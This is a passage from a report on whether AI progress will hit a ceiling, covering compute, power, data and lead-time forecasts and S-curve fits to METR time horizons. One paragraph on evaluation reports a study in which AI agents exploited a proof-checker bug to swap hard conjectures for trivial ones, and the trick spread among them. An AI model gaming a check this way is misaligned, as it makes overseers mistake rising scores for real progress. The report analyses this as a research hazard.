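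This advice stops people from quietly moving a line after a model has crossed it. It does much less to test Carlini's own belief, which doesn't specify a line. When a model does something a critic called impossible, that refutes the critic's limit but only slightly lowers the chance of a limit that nobody has thought of.

### Four lines from 2025, checked against 2026

Carlini offered four candidate lines for readers who had none of their own. He thought that models had already partly crossed three of them.

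One argument from critics was that a language model could never reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Models get around this by writing out intermediate steps. Genewein and colleagues cite a case from 2026 in which AI translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A model can still hold only a limited amount of text at once, but this limit is no longer much of a guide to what AI can do in practice.

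Another proposed limit is that a model's output can never be better than the best of its training data. By 2025 there was already a counterexample in chess, where researchers had trained language models on weak players' games and got stronger play than any of those games contained. Carlini's proposed limit, on producing new knowledge, was closely related. He thought it might be the last barrier and that models would perhaps never pass it, but they did in less than two years. The 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues list include two AI proofs that appeared in no training text. One shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The other is a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean.

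The remaining line, that models can't learn from small amounts of data, has held up best. Examples of such learning are picking up a new board game from its rules or a programming language from its manual. Carlini noted that OpenAI's o3 could already solve abstract puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great expense. As Amodei stresses, models do learn from the material they are given. But Genewein and colleagues still count lasting learning, beyond what fits into one conversation, among the large open problems, and say that current models struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments.

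Doubters can now concede that AI systems produce new results and still doubt that they can form new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes an "abstraction barrier": systems that learn mainly from human writing may recombine human concepts brilliantly without ever forming their own. The DeepMind survey illustrates this by imagining a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, but with only the science known before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

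That is probably true, but no single person in 1650 could have done it either. It took many thousands of scientists and centuries of experiments. A fair test would give the model many copies of itself, laboratories and time. Nobody can run even the simple version, because people before Newton did not write the trillions of words needed for training. Carlini also expected this line to be hard to state precisely, since most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. Genewein and colleagues think that if the barrier exists, individual systems might level off near human ability while large groups of them still go far beyond it. Systems that had to test new concepts against the physical world would also still advance, but at the speed of experiments, which are slower than computation.

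### A minority scenario and an age of research

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told the Guardian in January 2026 that there is a "clear possibility" of hitting a wall, meaning a difficulty that researchers don't foresee now and can't quickly solve. He called this scenario unlikely and expected progress to continue.

Bengio's wall is a rarer event than the trouble Carlini has in mind, because it requires that developers find no quick solution. Developers could run into a serious surprise, spend six months on it and carry on, which would fit both predictions. But Bengio's "unlikely" could mean anything from a few per cent to perhaps 40%. He warned that a stall could cause a financial crash because many investors expect advances to continue at the current pace, and the difference between those figures matters a great deal to them.

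Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, was more definite. He told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel a year later, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to research, but with very big computers. He did not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Unlike Carlini, he named a suspected cause, which is that models generalise much worse than people do.

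What happened to GPT-4.5 suggests that Sutskever was right about pre-training. But AI kept improving because developers scaled reinforcement learning and reasoning instead. Amodei agrees that models need far more data than people do, but thinks this doesn't matter if training is broad enough. DeepMind's safety plan counts the search for better algorithms as part of the current paradigm, so by that definition an age of research would not be a break from it. Sutskever's company has much less money than its rivals and would gain if ideas came to matter more than compute, while Amodei would gain if compute mattered more.

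Yann LeCun, until recently the chief AI scientist at Meta, believes that truly advanced AI will need "world models" trained on physical data and not just on language, according to Landymore in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. If LeCun is right, the limit has been visible for years and the industry has chosen to ignore it.

A panel of 12 experts reached a milder conclusion in November 2026. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks such a panel to assess the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that it is running into constraints on data and compute, which shifts the frontier towards reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says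 scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel considers compute for frontier models too expensive and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to drive the next phase.

The same panel says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five. The two findings are compatible if a shortage in one kind of scaling does not necessarily slow AI as a whole. But reasoning at length also uses compute, so moving to it eases the data shortage more than the compute shortage. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) relates that another Stanford assessment, the 2026 AI Index, concludes that capability is accelerating, not plateauing. The Index's evidence includes a programming test on which scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. That is impressive, but once scores are near 100%, the test can no longer show either further progress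 or a plateau.

AI100 also has reason to be modest about its own forecasts. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 panel, revisited the 2021 panel's predictions when he presented the new findings at Stanford. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the talk would discuss why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

### Tasks that nobody can grade automatically

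A limit could already be affecting AI without showing up in the usual charts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Benchmarks could miss such a gap, Naam explains, because testers need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, so they tend to choose clear-cut ones and leave out the messiness of real work. Test scores might therefore keep rising even if models stopped improving at work that nobody can mark automatically.

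Amodei assigns this weakness a probability of about 5%. He replies that skills already carry over from checkable tasks to others. OpenAI's agents provide some support for this, since they have also improved quickly on the company's own research tasks. A widening gap doesn't prove that a limit exists, because the gap would also widen if models were improving at both kinds of task but faster at the checkable ones. To tell the difference, researchers would have to track open-ended work separately over several years, using human judges, which is slow and expensive.

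### Seven bottlenecks and their counter-forces

Genewein and colleagues have published the most systematic list of things that might hold AI back. They are mainly interested in the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean AI that is more capable than large organisations of people. Most of their seven bottlenecks could take effect earlier, however. They pair each one with forces that might overcome it:

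| Bottleneck | How it could hold AI back | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data grows more slowly than models need | Generated data, simulations, learning by interaction, methods that need less data |
| Money and natural resources | Investment, chips, energy or building sites can't keep up | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
| Neural networks | Large pre-trained networks can't reach human-level general intelligence, whatever developers add to them | Research on extensions and replacements, partly by AI |
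| Harder research | Each further advance takes more effort | AI that finds better hypotheses and needs fewer experiments |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form its own | Groups of AI systems, learning from raw experience |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability quickly and reliably above human level | AI that writes tests or assists human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead to caps on AI | Commercial pressure and rivalry between states |

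Whether data limits scaling depends on how developers use what models generate. A model trained repeatedly on its own raw output stops improving and can get worse. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero avoided this by searching ahead for better moves than its network first suggested, then training the network on those moves. It repeated this process until it played at a superhuman level. Language models can do something similar by using extra compute to improve their answers before training on them, but only where there is a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

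The data bottleneck therefore leads to the evaluation bottleneck. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Training models against a faulty test like this would make them better at exploiting the fault, and their developers could mistake the rising scores for progress.

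The increasing difficulty of research seems less likely to limit scaling if AI can do the research. Chip progress has needed an 18-fold increase in researchers since the 1970s. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the original cost after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that harder research may slow progress only slightly, unless AI progress ends before AI becomes useful for research. Their calculation covers only the researchers' thinking, and AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Their numbers would also stop growing if effective compute stopped growing.

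Shortages of money and materials tend to move from one input to the next. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Albergotti that the scarce item was then memory chips but would "probably be something else tomorrow" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). He too expects a constraint that he can't name, though he thinks it will slow progress rather than stop it, and he sees some benefit in that. Political resistance has also become more concrete. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere unless too many places refuse.

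The doubt about neural networks is the hardest to assess, because the evidence so far fits either outcome. Models still make things up, follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, and have trouble expressing how unsure they are. Each generation has reduced these faults somewhat. Genewein and colleagues can't tell whether the improvement will continue or whether some of the faults come from training on large collections of existing data, in which case developers would need a different method.

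Their general reason for leaving all seven open is that a bottleneck's importance depends on the strength of its counter-forces, and that balance will change as AI improves. Several of the counter-forces rely on AI to generate the data, do the research and write the tests. Better AI would therefore make these bottlenecks easier to overcome, which would lead to still better AI. If progress faltered, the remedies would arrive later or not at all, and a small obstacle could last for years. Today's balance between bottlenecks and counter-forces is weak evidence of which will happen.

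Even after a bottleneck has taken effect, it is hard to tell whether it is a friction or a lasting blocker. In the first months, both would look much the same to developers, with new models improving less than expected and no agreement about why.

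## How do forecasters estimate the bottlenecks they know about?

Forecasters can estimate a shortage of electricity, chips or data much more easily than a limit nobody has identified, because they can look up the current supply of each and how fast it is growing. Google DeepMind relied on one such estimate, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), when it argued that compute and data could keep growing at their historical rates for five years.

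Epoch AI wanted to know whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The largest training runs of 2024 used around 5e25 FLOP, which is a 5 followed by 25 zeros. Six years of fourfold growth would multiply that by about 4,000, to 2e29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which took 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

The study covers four constraints: electric power, chip production, data, and latency (the delay as signals pass through a network of chips). For each, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could put into a single training run, and converted that amount into FLOP. The smallest of the four results is the size of the largest feasible run.

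### From supplies to training runs

Epoch AI estimated how much power a single training run could use in 2030. It started from the roughly 40 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity in the United States, which would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Web services and other ordinary uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the largest share would hold a third of that and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, or about 8 GW. Uncertainty at each step widens the estimate to between 2 and 45 GW.

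A single campus could probably supply only 1 to 5 GW of power, so the largest runs would have to combine data centres in different regions. The distance between them matters little, because even around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, the sites could exchange updates about nine times a second, which is enough for a run far larger than 2e29 FLOP.

To work out how much power a run of 2e29 FLOP needs, Epoch AI scaled up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024:

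1. Meta trained the model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With cooling and supporting equipment, each chip needs 1,700 watts, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger.
3. By 2030, chips should do four times as much computation per watt. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones should double that again. If the run also lasts three times as long, it can spread the same work over more time. Together these changes reduce the power by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24.
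4. The run therefore needs 5,000 ÷ 24, or a little over 200, times as much power as Llama's. That is about 6 GW.

Epoch AI measures chip supply in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. It expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to that memory. In the median projection, one developer could train on 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

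The data estimate uses the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and the rule of thumb that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters and a training run of 7.5e28 FLOP. Web text used once is therefore not enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI added images and video, allowed for several passes over the same data, and discarded most of it as low quality, which left the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens.

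This range is very wide, partly because nobody knows how much text an image is worth. Epoch AI allowed anything from 2 to 290 tokens for an image or a second of video. Converting tokens to FLOP widens the range further. Developers enlarge the model along with the data, so compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, and a 50-fold range in tokens becomes more than 3,000-fold in compute. Epoch AI noted that sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might exhaust the data with a tenth of the compute or less. It left them out of the estimate because researchers understand their scaling laws poorly.

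Latency limits training because some steps must happen in order. A model updates its parameters after each batch of data, and the next batch can't start until that update is done. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the output of the previous layer. Adding chips doesn't remove these delays. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size these add little. Epoch AI estimated that latency would cap training runs of up to nine months at somewhere between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

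| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) | Illustrative chance that it allows 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 | 50% |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 | 80% |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 | 82% |
| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3e30–1e32 | Nearly 100% |

Power is the tightest constraint and chips come next. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. The chips for it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch did not try to determine whether anyone would pay.

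### All four at once

Epoch AI gives each range as an 80% confidence interval, meaning it sees an 80% chance that the true value lies inside. The last column of the table is this report's own simple illustration, based on treating each range as the middle 80% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For chips, the curve is centred on about 7e29 FLOP, and 2e29 lies 0.83 standard deviations below that, which gives an 80% chance that chips allow a run of that size.

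A run is feasible only if all four constraints allow it. If they were independent, the chance would be 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.82 × 1.00, or about 33%. On the same assumptions, a run of about 1e29 FLOP would have an even chance of being feasible. Considering only the tightest constraint therefore overstates the size of that run by a factor of two, or six months of growth at fourfold a year.

The constraints are correlated, because investors who pay for more chips will also pay for more electricity. Epoch AI's model includes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data centre power and growth in chip production. Positive correlation makes it more likely that all the supplies will be sufficient. If the power and chip limits in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the joint chance would rise from 33% to about 37%. With perfect correlation among all four limits, it would reach 50%, because whenever there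 was enough power, there would also be enough of the other three.

Epoch AI's caution probably matters more. It assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. But developers can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, and power would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. Epoch also left out synthetic data, which models generate. It calculated roughly that generating good synthetic data takes about as much compute as training on it, so a developer who ran out of human data might need about twice as much compute but wouldn't have to stop. If data were no constraint, the independent estimate would rise from 33% to 40%. If the chance of having enough power were also 80% instead of 50%, the estimate would be 64%.

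Accounting for a constraint missing from the list would lower the estimate. If a fifth constraint had an independent one-in-five chance of preventing the run, the estimate would fall from 33% to 26%.

The illustration shows that a reader can't conclude the run is probably feasible just because 2e29 falls inside or below each of the four ranges. Epoch AI may still have been right to call the run likely, because its ranges were deliberately conservative.

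### When human text runs out

Of the four inputs, data has the most widely quoted forecast dates. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

The estimate changed more because of new findings about existing text than because of new text. Villalobos and his colleagues had based their 2022 estimate of high-quality text largely on curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model at least as well, which meant that much more of the web counted as usable. Experiments also showed that developers can train a model on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which makes the existing stock last longer.

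Such revisions change the dates relatively little. Language-model datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. At that rate, finding five times as much text would delay exhaustion by about 19 months.

In the same report, Epoch AI thought developers might exhaust public human text before 2027. This could happen early partly because companies often train small models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, since small models are cheaper to run.

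Running out of human text would be less of a problem now than it seemed in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts. Developers can generate text in large quantities, since OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day for users in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. It is still uncertain whether synthetic data can replace human text outside fields with checkable answers. The forecast date for exhausting human text is therefore a poor guide to when scaling will stop.

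### How the forecasts look in late 2026

*AI in 2030* updated Epoch AI's estimate of the largest training run to about 1e29 FLOP by 2030 if trends continued. This was half the figure in the 2024 study, but the run was expected to need about 10 GW instead of 6. The length of training runs could explain most of this difference. The 2024 calculation assumed runs would become three times as long. A year later, Epoch AI thought their length might level off, and cited reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. A developer who trains for too long risks being overtaken by a rival who starts later with better chips and methods.

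Without longer runs, training with 2e29 FLOP would take about 17 GW by the 2024 calculation, twice what Epoch AI thought the best-supplied company could probably assemble. The 2024 study also looks optimistic in assuming that 80% of a developer's compute could go into training. *AI in 2030* found that running models for users had been taking 60–80%, which leaves at most 40% for training. A training share of 20–40% would make the largest run two to four times smaller. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would need another six to twelve months to make up the difference.

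Chip production is close to the 2024 projection. Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers by late 2025. *AI in 2030* projects that the world's installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year, which would bring it to about 420 million by the end of 2029. A training run that could use 26% of that, as the 2024 study assumed, would have about 109 million, slightly more than the median forecast of 100 million.

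Chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect customers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Installed computing capacity has been growing more slowly than training compute, which increases four- to fivefold a year. This hasn't held back training so far because a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's capacity in 2025. At these rates, one run would need all of it in about five to seven years, unless runs became longer or more efficient. Training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, but not much longer unless chip production speeds up. Epoch AI thinks a speedup would require dramatic economic changes, since investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

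Data centres have grown fast enough to keep up with the fourfold trend. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000 in May 2026. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site at the start of 2028. Using the 2024 study's assumptions about chip speed, Hyperion could perform about 4.6e28 FLOP in six months, around seven times what the trend requires by then, although Meta will also need the site for other work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, while *AI in 2030* assumed 2.1-fold growth in the power for frontier training.

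Spending has grown even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short of demand.

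*AI in 2030* named investment as the largest uncertainty. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would take Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion, more than three times what the largest cloud companies together expected to invest in 2026. In June, Epoch AI calculated that five of those companies were on course, by the end of the year, to be spending more on infrastructure than their operations brought in, which would force them to borrow or use savings. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

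Developers may never use 2e29 FLOP in one training run, even if they can. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 gave them a reason to put compute into reinforcement learning, experiments and running agents instead. If the largest run stays below 2e29 FLOP, that alone would not show that any of the four constraints had taken effect.

### Why building takes longer as compute grows

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that inputs may arrive too late to sustain the trend, even if all of them eventually become available. They define lead time as the period between planning a project to build a new model and releasing the model.

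| A company's investment in compute | What it has to do | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
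| $300 billion | Pay for a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase compute in steps because the returns are uncertain. An investor who increases it a thousandfold at once could lose everything if the resulting model disappoints. It is safer to increase it tenfold, release the model and see how much it earns before deciding on another tenfold increase. But each step takes longer to build than the last, so investors also wait longer to see the returns.

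Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Growing lead times would delay this to around 2035. The size of the delay is very uncertain. In their closing caveats, Edelman and Ho give eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and think even four months is plausible.

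Lead times would slow the growth of a company's total compute first. Edelman and Ho thought developers could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips away from other uses.

The slowdown that Edelman and Ho expected soon has not appeared in the companies' spending. OpenAI's growth has risen from 2.2-fold to threefold a year. Epoch AI (2025) also found that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, at the lower end of Edelman and Ho's estimate. Their account of investors looks doubtful too, because Anthropic signed its long cloud computing agreements without waiting for the returns on each step.

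But the argument depends most on chip factories, which take longest to build, and spending has only begun to reach the level at which companies need new ones. More money cannot quickly produce more chips if the factories are full. The fall in chip sales growth from sixfold to 2.5-fold is consistent with this limit, although 2023 was exceptional and growth would probably have slowed anyway.

### From slower compute to slower AI

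How much a slowdown in compute would matter depends on how far AI progress relies on it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Their first equation makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

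Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve. Researchers find better ones by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Compute therefore lengthens the time horizon both by allowing larger training runs and by supporting the experiments that improve algorithms.

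Time horizons and OpenAI's compute had both grown at roughly constant rates until 2025. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. For instance, if horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would start doubling every 14 months.

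Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, and a tenfold increase in compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama models on the same data whatever their size, so the ratio of data to parameters varied within the family. Adjusting for this ratio improved the fit but didn't remove all of the curvature. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

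Their forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. This delay is longer because AI reaches the 80% milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth has slowed.

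If the curvature in the data is real, each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a version with this curvature, the slowdown delayed a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two.

The model leaves out human researchers and, more importantly, AI researchers. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly, so that halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI can improve algorithms quickly without more computing power for experiments, progress no longer has to slow in proportion to compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen and say that their model stops applying if it does.

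Events since November 2025 also cast doubt on the starting assumption that the horizon doubles steadily every seven months. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and at that pace the horizon would have reached about four hours by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the interval was 5 hours.

The faster AI progresses now, the less a later slowdown would delay any given milestone. If a month is counted as 167 working hours, AI would need just under four more doublings after Claude Opus 4.6 to reach a one-month horizon. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days. At that rate, AI would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, or near the end of that year if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours. Both dates fall before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections, so the slowdown would delay only longer tasks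 and higher levels of reliability.

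## Can the data reveal a ceiling before it is reached?

A forecast of chip and electricity supply shows how far developers can scale, but not how capable the resulting models will be. To judge that, forecasters check whether past gains in capability have begun to level off. But growth towards a ceiling can look almost exactly like growth without one until capability has risen much of the way to the ceiling.

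### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, the moment when y reaches half of K and stops speeding up. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is nearly the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). The exact relation is:

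logistic value = exponential value × (1 − y/K)

The logistic curve is therefore 10% below the exponential at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% below it at half the ceiling. The table shows a quantity that initially doubles every four months.

| Share of the ceiling | How many times higher the exponential is | Current doubling time | Months after reaching 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 4.0 months | −14 |
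| 10% | 1.1 | 4.4 months | 0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 5.3 months | 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 months | 13 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 months | 19 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 months | 25 |

Growing from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes about 13 months. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, the data won't reveal the ceiling for most of that time. Once the quantity is further below its earlier trend than measurement error could explain, it can double at most once more. Errors of this size are realistic. For example, METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

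More early data doesn't help much, because it determines the growth rate r but not the ceiling K. If a logistic curve initially doubles every four months, doubling its ceiling and moving its inflection point four months later leaves the early curve almost unchanged. So does raising the ceiling a thousandfold and moving the inflection point 40 months later.

Forecasters can still rule out a ceiling that is very close. Suppose they would notice if the doubling time rose from four months to five. On a logistic curve, this happens at 20% of the ceiling, so if they see no such change, the ceiling must be more than five times the current value. But the curve could still reach half its ceiling within about eight months.

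All of this assumes a logistic curve. Some other S-curves, such as the Gompertz curve that biologists fit to tumour growth, have a percentage growth rate that falls from the beginning, so the data would reveal a ceiling much earlier. Nobody knows which shape AI progress would follow if it had a ceiling.

### S-curves fitted to METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the usual data for this test. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. METR had fitted the same kind of curve in its original study and found an inflection point far in the future.

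A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. The best models just before and after the inflection, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in METR's data, so the implied ceiling is roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling in February 2026, the month the paper came out, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had since changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five to six hours. That is about half of Opus 4.6's estimated horizon, though the interval around that estimate extends down to 5.3 hours.

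The fit had looked very good, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. Those figures correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But an error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of five minutes would add about 29 to the sum of squares, while a 30-minute miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would add 900. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold miss counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't directly comparable, since the fits minimised different quantities.

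They also propose a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They date the first inflection to November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and the second to June 2026. When one technology levels off, the rapid early growth of the next can keep the product rising almost exponentially. They prove that a product of many evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing this way until the last one flattens. This pattern matches developers' move from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning. It also means that a straight line on a logarithmic chart may depend on new methods arriving in time.

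If the two-part model is right, the contribution of reasoning could at most double after June 2026. There is no clear sign of that limit yet, though five months is early to detect an inflection. In November, METR published an updated plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one themselves.

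METR rejects the logistic fit because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the data can give "wildly different asymptotes" when the data cover only the left-hand side of the curve. This sensitivity is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four statistical models that fit METR's results about equally well but make very different forecasts.

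The strongest evidence against a nearby ceiling is that growth has sped up. METR's doubling time is 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. On a single logistic curve, the doubling time only gets longer. But a new S-curve stacked on an old one can speed growth up for a while, so the acceleration fits a series of ceilings better than a single one.

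### How much of the bend is in the ruler

Part of the acceleration came from METR's new tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the new one. The new set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of several recent models, which made the trend steeper. A different choice of tasks could have made it flatter.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human times. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. Adding the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor can't create or hide a ceiling, because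 it moves the whole curve up or down without bending it, but an error that grows with task length can. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which only METR could check. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and the best models' horizons look shorter than they should.

The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours,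 although both are tenfold gains.

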